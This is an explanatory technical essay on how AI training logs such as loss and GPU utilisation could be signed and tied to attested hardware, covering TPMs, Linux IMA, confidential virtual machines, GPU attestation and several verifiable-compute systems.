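# Binding AI Training Metrics to Attested Accelerator Hardware

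## Why a training log needs a signature, and what attestation is

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, which are chips that do most of the arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. A big run can occupy thousands of them for months. During the run, software logs training metrics: the loss (how wrong the model's predictions are), the reward (if the model learns by trial and error), the learning rate (how far each step moves the model's weights), throughput, and GPU utilisation. Engineers watch these metrics to catch a run that is going wrong.

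Other people have begun to want training logs as evidence. A regulator may need to know how much computation went into a model, and a state that has signed an AI agreement may need to know whether its rival is complying. Researchers face a more everyday version of the problem. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) observe that every claim about a trained model rests at first on trust in whoever trained it, because checking the claim would mean repeating an expensive run.

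The developer trains the model, owns or rents the machines, and hands over the log. The verifier is the outside party that must decide whether to believe the log. Binding metrics to attested hardware would let the verifier rely less on the developer's word and more on signatures from chips whose keys the developer cannot access.

### An ordinary log

One entry in an experiment log looks roughly like this:

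`step=12000  loss=2.314  learning_rate=0.0003  gpu_utilisation=97%`

No run produced these particular numbers, and nothing about them gives that away.

In a real log, two programs supply the values. Weights & Biases (W&B) sells a typical tracker. According to W&B's *Overview*, the training script calls `wandb.Run.log()` with whatever names and values the programmer has chosen, here the loss and the learning rate. The tracker saves them in a local folder and then copies them to a server. The tracker itself gets GPU utilisation from `nvidia-smi`, NVIDIA's monitoring tool. W&B logs such system metrics every 15 seconds, regardless of the training step.

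The logging function accepts any number, whatever its origin. A sample script in W&B's *Import and export data* logs five random numbers as "loss", and the last one, 0.041, looks like a good result. Another short script on the same page sets the accuracy of a finished run to 0.9, and W&B warns elsewhere that changing a run's summary destroys the previous value. W&B's *Track CSV files with experiments* explains how to turn a spreadsheet of old results into runs on a dashboard. Its sample table lists the same six training losses for three models of different depths, and the script would upload all three.

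These features help people import old results or fix a mislabelled field, but they also mean that a convincing dashboard is no evidence of a run. Developers can also fake GPU utilisation, even though a tool reads it from the driver. They can replace the software on their machine that the reading passes through, or keep the GPUs busy with something else. The account key that the tracker requires links the upload to an account but doesn't show how anyone got the numbers.

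### Hashes, signatures and a key in a chip

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one digit of one loss value in a training log produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If a developer publishes a log's hash on the day a run ends, others can detect any later edits to the log, but the developer could still have made up the log before hashing it.

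A digital signature adds an identity. The signer holds a private key *sk* and gives out a matching public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes

*s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)),

where H is the hash function. Anyone with *pk* can then check that *s* fits *m*, and without *sk* it is infeasible to produce an *s* that passes. So a valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. Whether the bytes are true is another matter, and a good deal turns on who holds the key. *AIBoMGen* (2026), for example, describes a prototype training platform that signs models, datasets and metrics with a single key pair managed by the platform. That is useful if the verifier trusts whoever runs the platform. If the developer runs it, the signature is the developer's own word in a more durable form.

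This explains the interest in keys that the developer never holds. A root of trust is the component, usually a key fixed in a chip, that the verifier must trust without further proof. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the internet engineers' standard account of attestation. It describes roots of trust as the components about which the device generates no evidence, so someone else, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for them.

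From this root, a machine can extend trust upwards as it starts. Start-up happens in stages: code in read-only memory loads a bootloader, which loads the operating system's kernel, which loads everything else. There are two ways to police the stages:

- Under secure boot, each stage checks the next one's signature and refuses to start code that no approved party has signed.
- Under measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and stores the hash where later code cannot rewrite it. Such a hash is a measurement, a word that in this field refers to firmware, software or settings and not to training metrics.

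Measured boot blocks nothing. A machine with a doctored kernel starts normally and ends up with an unfamiliar hash in its records. A common way to protect those records is a register that software can extend but not overwrite. Each new component *c* changes the register's value from *r* to

*r′* = H(*r* ‖ H(*c*)),

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so a malicious kernel that has already started can add to the register but cannot return it to the value that an honest start would have produced.

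### Remote attestation, step by step

Attestation is a signed report of measurements that a remote party can check against known good values. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, explains that without attestation, whoever runs the machine could leave the workload unprotected while claiming it was protected, alter the code before loading it, or run a different program, and the remote party would see no difference.

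The exchange goes like this:

1. In the factory, the manufacturer installs a private key in the chip, or the chip generates its own. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it takes its measurements.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the nonce and, in many designs, a short field that the running software can fill as it likes.
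5. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificate chain, from the chip's key through any intermediate certificates to the manufacturer's root certificate, which the verifier already holds.
6. The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent. Otherwise an operator could save a report from a day when the machine was in good order and present it again later.
7. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the known good hashes that the maker of the firmware or software has supplied. The rule may demand an exact match or accept any of several approved versions.

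If every check passes, the verifier has evidence that a genuine protected environment "was launched with the approved software state" (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). The report describes the environment's state at launch.

A program can hash a training log, put the hash in the report's free field and obtain a hardware signature over it. The chip signs that field without checking what it means, so the verifier learns that a machine that started in a known state presented this hash, and must still infer from that whether the numbers are true. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and the signed values may be much older. In their harmless example, boot-time values wait in storage until the network comes up, but a loss curve that somebody invented last month could get a fresh signature today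 in the same way.

### Five claims a signature might support

"The metrics are signed" can therefore mean quite different things. It helps to separate five claims, roughly in order of difficulty.

1. Genuine chip. A real chip from the stated manufacturer made the signature. The certificate chain settles this, provided that the private key has never left the chip.

2. Known firmware. The chip was running a recognised version of its built-in low-level software. Here the verifier needs a trustworthy measurement and a reference value on top of a genuine chip. Both are within reach, because the manufacturer writes the firmware and ships the same versions to everyone. NVIDIA describes the attestation of its GPUs in just these terms: the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware.

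3. Known software. The operating system, drivers, training framework and training script were particular known versions. No manufacturer can supply a reference value for a developer's private script. The verifier, or someone the verifier trusts, has to read the code and confirm that it yields the measured hash, and then do so again whenever the developer changes it, which may well happen in the middle of a long run.

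4. Metric computed from real training state. The logged loss came from the model's actual weights and data at that step. A hash taken before a program starts identifies the program, but leaves open what happens to it afterwards. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, make this complaint about existing systems for attesting machine learning. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a library such as PyTorch can swap a model's weights after the system has hashed them, and the attestation will look the same. Their own system checks a program's memory writes and indirect function calls as it runs. In their tests each request took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. That was for answering requests with finished models, which is some way from training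 a large one on GPUs.

5. Nothing left out. The log covers every step, chip and run that it ought to cover. A signature is evidence about the record that carries it and has no bearing on a record that nobody made. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that developers could report selectively unless the verifier knows which devices made up the cluster. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, draw the same line between authentic records and comprehensive ones, where the developer can neither delete a record nor refrain from making it. Chaining the entries, so that each contains the hash of the one before, exposes a deletion from the middle of a log. It does nothing about a second run that the developer never logged.

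The claims don't strictly depend on each other in this order. A power meter on the building could reveal undeclared computation without any chip signatures, so evidence about omissions can be available before the other claims are secure. But in a scheme that relies on signatures alone, each claim needs most of the support required for the claims above it, plus something new.

### The customer as the suspect

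The most developed form of this machinery is confidential computing, whose designers were guarding against a different adversary, the platform's owner or operator. It protects data while a processor is working on it, inside a trusted execution environment, which is an isolated region that other software on the machine can neither read nor alter and that can attest to its starting state. A hospital that rents cloud servers, for instance, may want to keep the cloud company's staff from seeing patient records. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the field's industry body, gives the aim as reducing the owner's or operator's access until an attack by that route is no longer "economically or logically viable".

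The hospital has no motive to deceive itself about its own program. With a training log, the customer is the developer, who wrote the program, chose the data and wants an outsider to believe the output. The Confidential Computing Consortium says that a data owner must trust at least two parties, the hardware manufacturer and whoever is responsible for the code inside the protected environment. For a training log, that second party is the developer. The isolation still works as designed, but it protects a dishonest logging program from interference just as well as an honest one, and it prevents the verifier from looking inside.

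The problem is worse if the developer also operates the machines. The Confidential Computing Consortium says confidential computing should protect against some simple physical attacks, such as monitoring a memory bus or plugging in a hostile device. It excludes attacks that need long or invasive access to the hardware, and concedes that states may weigh the cost of an attack differently from ordinary criminals. A developer with its own data centre has as much access as it wants, while one that rents would probably need the cloud company's help to get it.

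There are precedents for distrusting a device's owner. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases the owner must not be able to extract the attestation key, and give mobile phones and login authenticators as examples. These are only partial precedents, because a forged training record could be worth far more than a forged login.

### Where to make or check the record

Proposals for dealing with this suspect fall into four views.

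- On the host: a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that stores and signs measurements of the server, vouches for the machine, and a logging agent on that machine collects and signs the metrics.
- In a confidential virtual machine: the developer trains inside an encrypted and isolated virtual machine joined to the GPU, and auditors check the workload logs against its signatures, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers possible in the near term.
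- In the accelerator: the chip that does the training also signs workload certificates, which Baker and colleagues describe as statements of the code and data behind a result.
- Outside the developer's chips: separate equipment gathers evidence against which to check the developer's account, as with the network taps that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose for hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre.

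## Signing on the host with a trusted platform module and a logging agent

Signing on the host is the cheapest of the four options because most servers already have a trusted platform module (TPM). The TPM attests the server's software, and the logging agent, an approved program on that server, signs the training metrics.

This approach has practical advantages. The GPU needs no security features, so older accelerators and other vendors' chips qualify. The training script needs about one extra line of code to send each loss value to the agent as well as to the usual tracker. Linux vendors already support the host side. SUSE, for example, documents remote attestation with Keylime, an open-source tool that collects and checks TPM evidence. The slowdown also seems small. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) found no noticeable slowdown when a server compiled the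 Linux kernel while hashing every program it ran and every file its administrator account read. Keylime could detect a policy violation in under a second. Training is a different workload, and hashing terabytes of training data would take significant time, but the policy can exclude that data.

### What a TPM records and signs

A TPM has 8 to 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs), each of which holds one hash. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) gives the standard account of how they work. Software can change a register only by the extend rule of measured boot, which replaces the old value with a hash of that value and the new measurement. Only a reboot clears the register. By convention, register 0 covers the firmware, register 4 the boot loader, register 7 the rules for secure boot, and register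 10 whatever the operating system measures once it is running. An update to one component therefore doesn't change the registers that cover the others.

A single register may summarise thousands of measurements, which can't be recovered from its hash. The machine therefore keeps an event log that lists everything it measured. The log needs no signature of its own because the verifier can check it against the register. To do this, the verifier starts from the register's initial value, applies the extend rule to each entry in order and compares the result with the register's actual value. The two won't match if anyone has altered, dropped or reordered an entry.

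The verifier gets the real register values in a quote, a data structure containing the chosen registers and the verifier's nonce. The TPM signs the quote with an attestation key that never leaves the TPM. A second key, certified by the TPM's manufacturer, lets the verifier confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM.

All this shows that the TPM received certain measurements in a certain order, but not that they were correct. Keylime's *Attestation Security* points out that the firmware and boot loader write the entries, and nothing in the TPM stops them from writing false ones. The verifier therefore has to trust the first code to run, which no earlier code has measured. Secure boot offers limited protection, because an attacker can install an old boot loader that has a known flaw but a still-valid signature. Keylime recommends that the verifier instead check the boot loader's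 hash against an up-to-date list. This check matters more here than usual because the developer can install any boot loader.

### Files that load after boot

The boot measurements end with the operating system's kernel. The logging agent, the Python interpreter and the training script all load later, but Linux can measure them with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which is part of the kernel. When a program first opens a file that the IMA policy covers, the kernel hashes the file, adds the hash to a log and extends register 10. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, the log's first entry is a hash of registers 0 to 9, which ties the log to the boot. IMA can also appraise files, refusing access to any file without a valid signature.

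For training logs, the policy must cover files that programs read as well as files they execute, because the kernel treats a Python script as a text file that the interpreter reads. A busy server opens files in a different order each time, so register 10 has no single correct value, and the verifier has to replay the log and look up every entry in a list of approved hashes.

A third problem is that the TPM does not check who sends it a measurement. The Keylime project warns that any program on the system can therefore append an entry to the IMA log, and the log will still match the register. The project considers this harmless for Keylime's normal purpose, catching unauthorised files, because an attacker can add entries but can't remove any. A verifier of training logs also wants evidence that the approved agent ran, but a developer could add an entry with the agent's hash without starting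 the agent. The log is more reliable evidence that no unapproved program ran.

### A key that works only on an approved machine

A TPM quote describes the host's state, but the metrics also need a signature. The TPM's attestation key is normally reserved for quotes, because an attacker could get a general-purpose key to sign a forged quote. The logging agent therefore needs its own signing key, which the TPM can make usable only when the host is in an approved state.

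The technique is called sealing. Whoever creates the key fixes a value *p*, computed from the registers of a machine in good order. Before each use the TPM in effect tests whether

H(PCR4 ‖ PCR7) = *p*,

and if the developer has booted a different kernel, the test fails and the key is useless. In the simpler version the TPM hands the unsealed key to the agent, where an administrator who can read the agent's memory can steal it. It's better to keep the key inside the TPM and have the agent send in hashes for signing. Either way the policy should use the boot registers, since register 10 is too changeable. Amazon's cloud does something similar, with a key service that can demand particular values of registers 4, 7 or 12 before it allows a key to be used.

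Sealing ties the key to a machine but does not restrict which program on that machine may use it. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) add this restriction in *PRA-TLS*, though for a different purpose, checking programs that send work to a protected region of the processor. Their system measures a small background program with IMA and uses SELinux, a Linux feature that enforces access rules even against administrators, to let only that program use the TPM's attestation key. IMA also measures the SELinux rules, so a verifier can tell if someone has loosened them. They assume that no attacker can modify the kernel after boot, and they treat attacks through software flaws in the kernel or the agent as out of scope.

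The general idea is older. *EmLog* (2017) reviews earlier systems, including one that started a logging program from a TPM-measured boot and gave it TPM-bound keys to sign log entries.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model on a server with eight GPUs, and a verifier wants the loss and the GPU utilisation.

1. The two sides agree on a disk image with a kernel, GPU driver, training framework, training script and logging agent. The verifier reads the code, builds the image and keeps the hashes.
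2. The server boots from the image, and the firmware and kernel extend the registers.
3. The TPM creates a signing key sealed to the approved boot registers. It signs a statement of the key's public half and of the policy attached to it.
4. Training starts. At each step the script sends its loss to the agent over a local connection. Once a minute, the agent asks the GPU driver for the chips' counters, such as utilisation, power and temperature.
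5. The agent puts both into a record, adds the hash of the previous record, and has the TPM sign the result. One record might read:

`record=4810  step=12000  loss=2.314  gpu_utilisation=97%  previous=8c1f...`

6. At random times the verifier sends a nonce and receives a quote with the event logs.

The verifier then checks the TPM's certificate, the nonce, the replayed logs and each logged hash. If those pass, it checks the signature on every record and looks for breaks in the chain.

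An audit may take place months later, when the model comes out. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes storing the evidence for such audits in a tamper-resistant public ledger, along with the policy and the link between each TPM and its attestation key at the time of attestation. If someone is later found to have compromised the server that registered the keys, auditors can use the ledger to identify the affected records.

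| Claim | Status in the example |
|---|---|
| Genuine chip | Met for the TPM, but not for the GPUs |
| Known firmware | Met for the server, but not for the GPUs |
| Known software | Met at the moment of loading, for files that the policy covers |
| Metric computed from real training state | Not met; the verifier infers it from having read the code |
| Nothing left out | Met in part: the chain exposes missing records in one agent's log, but not a second server without an agent |

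The GPU counters deserve more confidence than the loss. They pass through a standard driver and agent, which the verifier can approve once for all developers, whereas the loss comes from a script that the developer wrote and will want to change. However, the counters reveal little about which model is being trained, since a utilisation of 97% is consistent with almost any model.

### Virtual TPMs

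A rented virtual machine usually has a virtual TPM, which is software that emulates the chip. Its registers and quotes work in the same way, but its root of trust is different. Manufacturers certify physical TPMs against a specification. Keylime notes that virtual TPMs have no such certification programme, so the customer can typically rely only on the cloud provider's assurance that they work correctly.

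According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the hypervisor, the program that runs Amazon's virtual machines, signs the virtual TPM's report. Registers 0 and 1 hold constant values so that Amazon can update the earliest boot code without breaking anyone's checks. The verifier therefore learns nothing about that code and has to trust Amazon for it. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, Google's virtual TPM reports on the boot loader and kernel, while on some machines the AMD or Intel processor signs a separate report on the hardware and firmware environment. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) places the virtual TPM inside an encrypted and isolated virtual machine and replaces the TPM manufacturer's certificate with a report from the AMD processor.

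Trusting a virtual TPM means trusting the cloud provider that runs it. This is a weakness for a hospital worried about its provider, but it can be an advantage for training logs, because the developer being checked is the customer and the provider is a third party. A verifier that trusts Amazon might reasonably prefer Amazon's virtual TPM to a physical one in the developer's own building. If the developer runs the hypervisor, though, it also controls the virtual TPM, and the quotes provide no more assurance than the developer's own signature.

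### Limits of host signing, and the replies

A TPM receives hashes of boot stages and files, but it does not record what happens on the GPU, which holds the weights and does most of the computation. It can help establish that the server loaded the approved version of PyTorch, but not that this copy then trained the declared model.

Even on the host, a file's hash describes the file as it was when the kernel opened it. IMA documentation lists attacks that modify memory afterwards as out of scope, and Fedorkow and colleagues also leave continuous memory checking to later research. Makers of online games have a comparable problem because players own the machines on which the games run. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal to detect cheating with TPMs, can repeat its check in under three seconds, but neither it nor Keylime inspects running memory. Commercial anti-cheat software does, but it requires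 a driver inside the player's kernel.

IMA also misses some attacks within its scope and raises false alarms. Sasaki and colleagues describe experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected system updates made honest machines fail attestation, and five vulnerabilities let attackers evade IMA-based detection. Automatically generated policies reduced both problems, but a verifier would still have to expect some honest machines to fail attestation.

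In the most direct attack, a server administrator, who controls the agent's input, connects to the agent and sends it an invented loss. The unmodified agent will sign it, so the attack does not depend on a flaw.

Defenders of host signing reply that the machine image need not have an administrator. AWS (2025) lets customers verify that a machine runs a configuration that locks out their own administrators and users. The reference value for this check is the hash of an AWS *Attestable AMI*, a machine image with a single hash covering its entire contents, including applications and the boot process. If developers cannot log in, they cannot easily edit memory or impersonate the training script. A read-only disk prevents anyone from replacing files after the check, which is useful because Amazon's measurements cover only the initial boot. A small agent also helps because the verifier can read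 all of its code and it has fewer flaws to exploit.

These replies are good for the GPU counters but weaker for the loss. A locked image must still contain the developer's training script, and the developer can write that script to send the agent a false loss value without any administrator's help. *AIBoMGen* avoids this by forbidding custom scripts, on the grounds that users who could run arbitrary code could falsify the record. Its platform runs only pre-approved workflows, currently for classification and regression in TensorFlow. Few developers of large models would accept that restriction. More realistically, a verifier would review each change to the script, perhaps many times in one run, and host signing for the loss would depend largely on the quality of those reviews.

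### What fleet-monitoring software signs in 2026

Data-centre operators already run agents much like the one in the example. In 2026 NVIDIA made its own monitoring product, Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free. An open-source agent on each server sends GPU telemetry to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA advertises "integrity and attestation" as one of the product's three main functions.

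The attestation covers the GPU's firmware and configuration. The agent obtains measurements from the GPU, signed with a key that chains back to NVIDIA's root of trust, and a remote service compares them with reference values. pkg.go.dev's *attestation* (2026), the documentation for the agent's source code, lists the fields in each piece of evidence: the GPU's architecture, a certificate, the driver and firmware versions, the signed evidence and a nonce. There is no field for utilisation or any other training metric.

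The telemetry takes a separate route. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, it passes from the GPU through the driver and two layers of monitoring software to the agent, which exports it. NVIDIA's *Usage* describes uploads that use a stored access token to identify the account and an encrypted connection to protect the data in transit. In offline mode, the agent writes ordinary CSV or JSON files. None of this documentation describes a signature on the metrics, so a developer could alter the readings before upload without leaving a cryptographic trace.

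The two processes also run on different schedules. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration*, the agent by default exports metrics every minute and attests the GPU every 24 hours, with a minimum attestation interval of five minutes. The operator can switch off either process with a setting. This is sensible for a tool that helps operators find faulty hardware, and NVIDIA doesn't present the agent as a defence against operators.

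Fleet Intelligence could still supply part of the worked example. Its agent is open to inspection and already collects the GPU counters, and its attestation could fill two gaps in the table by showing that the GPUs are genuine and run known firmware. Someone would have to add the measured host, the sealed key and a channel for reporting the training loss. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, the agent's attestation works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, and only on systems that are not in confidential-computing mode.

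## Signing inside a confidential virtual machine joined to the GPU

A confidential virtual machine runs the whole training job, including the logging agent, out of reach of the server's administrator, so the administrator can no longer feed the agent false numbers. If the GPU is in confidential-computing mode, the protected area includes it too.

Supporters of this approach argue that developers could produce signed training records now, with chips already on sale. In *Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) regard software on the CPUs that manage the accelerators as the most straightforward option for outsiders. They estimate that if a manufacturer instead started building new security features into its accelerators, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. A confidential virtual machine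 can run an ordinary operating system and existing training code.

Auditors could begin by reading the logs themselves. Later, an approved program inside the virtual machine could check the logs and sign a certificate that the run complied with a rule, so the developer wouldn't have to reveal the model. Petrie and Aarne expect such programs to carry over to dedicated hardware when it becomes available.

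### How Intel and AMD isolate a virtual machine

The hypervisor can normally read and change the memory of any virtual machine it runs. Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) remove this access. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never has, and prevents the host from altering it unnoticed. The host still controls the disk and the network, and can shut the machine down. Data on the disk therefore needs its own encryption and integrity checks, as *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out.

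Intel's and AMD's technologies both measure the virtual machine at launch and can later sign a report containing the measurement, but they use different parts of the chip to do so. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes Intel's sequence. A component called the TDX module computes the measurement. When software in the virtual machine requests a report, the processor adds an authentication code that only it can compute. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, checks this code and signs the report, producing what Intel calls a quote. AMD instead uses a small security processor that holds the signing key and signs the report itself. Both kinds of report have a free 64-byte field, enough for two SHA-256 hashes.

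### Why the GPU depends on the CPU

A GPU runs instructions it receives from a driver and a program on the CPU. If those run in an ordinary virtual machine, the host can change the instructions or the data before they reach the GPU, and a genuine GPU will still run the altered computation. The GPU's own report would not reveal this, because it does not cover the training script. Intel (2026) therefore says that a GPU on its own is not a complete trusted execution environment.

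The confidential virtual machine exchanges keys with the GPU, and the two encrypt everything that crosses the link between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that machines with several Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the NVLink connections between GPUs. According to NVIDIA's white paper on its H100 GPU, the virtual machine begins executing code only after attesting the GPU.

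The verifier can then reason from the processor's report to the GPU's computation, because the report identifies the software in the virtual machine, that software controls what the GPU computes, and the encrypted link keeps the host from interfering.

Intel's Trust Authority, an online checking service, attests both parts in one procedure:

1. A client program in the virtual machine obtains a nonce.
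2. It collects a quote from the processor and, through the driver, a signed report and certificate chain from each GPU.
3. It sends everything in a single request, which can cover up to eight GPUs.
4. Trust Authority checks the quote itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares it with reference values.
5. Trust Authority checks the signature on NVIDIA's answer and places the answer inside its own signed token.

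The token contains an overall pass or fail result for the GPUs and a separate entry for each one. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, and if the service is slow, the nonce can expire before the token arrives. Intel also offers a local checker for the GPU evidence, but the checker still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A government that wanted to verify a foreign developer's log would therefore depend on two American companies, even if it ran the checker itself.

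Training software already uses this kind of attestation. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing* describes support for TDX, SEV-SNP and GPU attestation in NVIDIA FLARE, a framework in which several organisations train a model together. Participants exchange attestation tokens before a job starts, and each can refuse to join if another's token fails its policy. These tokens attest to the machines but not to the training metrics.

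### From a measured image to a signed log

A signed training log needs a way to extend this trust from the machine to each number. It could work as follows.

1. The developer and the verifier agree on a disk image with the operating system, GPU driver, training framework, training script and logging agent. The launch measurement must cover all of it. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters, one digest covers everything from the firmware to the workload.
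2. The processor measures the image and starts the virtual machine. The agent creates a private key *sk* and a public key *pk* in protected memory, and *sk* never leaves it.
3. The verifier sends a nonce *n*. The agent passes *n* to the GPUs and receives their signed reports, *G*.
4. The agent writes H(*pk* ‖ *n* ‖ *G*) into the free field of the processor's report, and the processor signs the report. Including *G* prevents the developer from later pairing this machine with a report from a GPU somewhere else.
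5. Training begins. At each step *i* the script hands its metrics to the agent, which forms a record *r*(*i*) and computes

*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i*−1) ‖ *r*(*i*)).

The starting value *h*(0) is a hash of the training configuration and the processor's report, which ties the chain to this run.

6. At intervals, perhaps once a minute, the agent signs the latest chain value with *sk*. One signature covers every record up to that point.
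7. When the script saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights, the agent hashes the file and puts the hash in the record for that step. This connects the log to an actual model.

The agent could instead ask the hardware to attest every record, but that is slower. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a hardware attestation on a protected Intel processor took 23 to 32 milliseconds, while a signature with a key that the hardware had attested once took 0.2 to 5 milliseconds. In the *PAL\*M* tests, which used newer equipment with an H100, attestation took about a second.

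Hashing the checkpoints takes longer than signing. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) report in *VerifiableFL* that hashing one gigabyte with SHA-256 took 687 milliseconds. At that rate, hashing the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, would take a little over a minute and a half. The agent could split the file among several processor cores and hash it while training continues.

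Long runs also crash and restart. The key disappears with the virtual machine's memory, so the new machine has to create another key and be attested again. Its first record should contain the last signed chain value and the hash of the checkpoint it loaded. Otherwise the verifier would have two separate logs with no evidence that the second continued the first.

### Steps 1000 and 1001

Suppose that the log contains these two records:

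`r(1000):  step=1000  loss=2.871  learning_rate=0.0003  checkpoint=e07b...`

`r(1001):  step=1001  loss=2.869  learning_rate=0.0003  checkpoint=none`

The chain value before these two records, *h*(999), is `5be0...` (all hashes here are invented). The agent hashes it together with the first record to get *h*(1000) = `a41c...`, then hashes that together with the second record to get *h*(1001) = `07d9...`. It then signs *h*(1001).

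The verifier makes its checks in this order:

1. The signature on the processor's report leads back to Intel or AMD, the launch measurement matches the agreed image, and debugging is off.
2. Each GPU report leads back to NVIDIA, contains the nonce *n* and matches the reference values.
3. The hash of *pk*, *n* and *G* equals the value in the free field. Without this check, *pk* could be anybody's key.
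4. The signatures on the chain values are valid under *pk*.
5. Recomputing the chain from *h*(0) through every record gives the signed values.
6. The hash of the model that the developer delivers matches the final checkpoint hash in the log.

Now suppose that the developer wants the model to look better and changes the loss at step 1000 from 2.871 to 2.471.

| | Original log | Edited log |
|---|---|---|
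| Loss in *r*(1000) | 2.871 | 2.471 |
| *h*(1000) | `a41c...` | `c93e...` |
| Loss in *r*(1001) | 2.869 | 2.869 |
| *h*(1001) | `07d9...` | `62f8...` |
| Signature on *h*(1001) | Valid | Invalid |

The record for step 1001 is the same as before, but its chain value has changed because it depends on the previous one. The developer can recompute every later hash because hashing needs no secret, but signing the new values requires *sk*, which existed only inside the virtual machine. Starting the same image again would produce a new key with a valid attestation, but the agent would sign only the losses that the new run reported.

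As with host signing, the verifier still has to read the training script, because it could report a false loss. But the developer can no longer bypass a script that reports the true loss, and the verifier now has evidence about the GPUs.

### A commercial notary

The start-up EQTY Lab sells the product closest to this pipeline, Verifiable Compute, which it announced in December 2024 with an endorsement from Intel (AIwire, 2024). EQTY Lab described it as a hardware-based notary that keeps a tamperproof record of every data object and piece of code in training and inference. Hedera, a partner company, says the product uses the protected environments on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and extends them to NVIDIA GPUs through confidential virtual machines.

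Petrie and Aarne summarise the design in the company's white paper. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine first loads, and a session key signs any code or data it loads later. An auditor who receives detailed logs can check them against these signatures. The session key has the same role as *sk*, although Petrie and Aarne mention signatures on code and data, not on a loss curve.

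There is much less public evidence about how well this approach works. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk for EQTY Lab, Morrison described a demonstration on MindEye 2, a medical-imaging model. The company certified the pipeline and let an auditor verify benchmark results without repeating the work or seeing the underlying information. Morrison put the computing overhead at 10% but gave no test set-up or baseline.

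In July 2025 EQTY Lab (2025) announced that Verifiable Compute ran on NVIDIA's Blackwell platform, and advertised a performance gain of over 400,000 times compared with "conventional methods". A developer would want to know how much the notary slows training, which this comparison does not measure. The only figure for that slowdown is Morrison's 10%.

### Attesting the inputs and results of training

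*Laminator*, an academic prototype from 2024, produces "verifiable property cards", which are short documents with attested facts about a model. It uses Intel SGX, an older technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. An approved script reads and hashes the dataset, trains the model, hashes the trained model and puts a hash of the script's output in the hardware's report. Other scripts attest the mix of people in a dataset or the model's accuracy on a test set. The accuracy card is a signed metric in the full sense, because approved code calculates the accuracy from a model and test set that the same code hashed.

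Duddu and colleagues found that hashing and attestation added at most 0.32% to training time, and 0.01% or less on their larger datasets, but their baseline was training that already ran inside SGX, without a GPU. In this setting, a text classifier with fewer than two million parameters took 59 hours to train.

Three of the four researchers then worked on *PAL\*M*, which appeared in January 2026 and moved the idea to Intel TDX with an H100. Its report on a training run covers hashes of the configuration, model architecture, tokenizer, dataset and finished model, together with the GPU's attestation. Chantasantitam and colleagues reported an overhead below 11% for common operations, again relative to a machine that was already confidential.

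Large datasets proved to be the expensive part. They don't fit in protected memory, so training software reads records from disk as needed, usually in random order. The host controls the disk and could swap a record after the agent had hashed the dataset. *PAL\*M* therefore hashes each record when training uses it. An ordinary hash chain would give a different result for every shuffle, so the system uses a multiset hash, which ignores order. If training reads each record *d*(*j*) once, the hash is

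MSH = *g*(*d*(1) ‖ 1) × *g*(*d*(2) ‖ 2) × ... × *g*(*d*(*N*) ‖ *N*),

where *g* turns a record into a number and the multiplication takes place in a finite field. The product is the same in any order. Including each record's position, *j*, exposes a host that returns a different record from the one the software asked for.

This protection can slow a job down. A task that computed statistics on a large book collection took 577 minutes with the multiset hash and 332 without it. When the data fitted in protected memory, one ordinary hash was enough, and measurement added about four seconds to a job of more than five hours. The multiset hash should slow heavy GPU training less, because computation takes up more of the time.

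Both prototypes attest the inputs and outputs of training, but neither signs the loss at each step. Signing it would require something like the record chain above.

### Signing without a secret in memory

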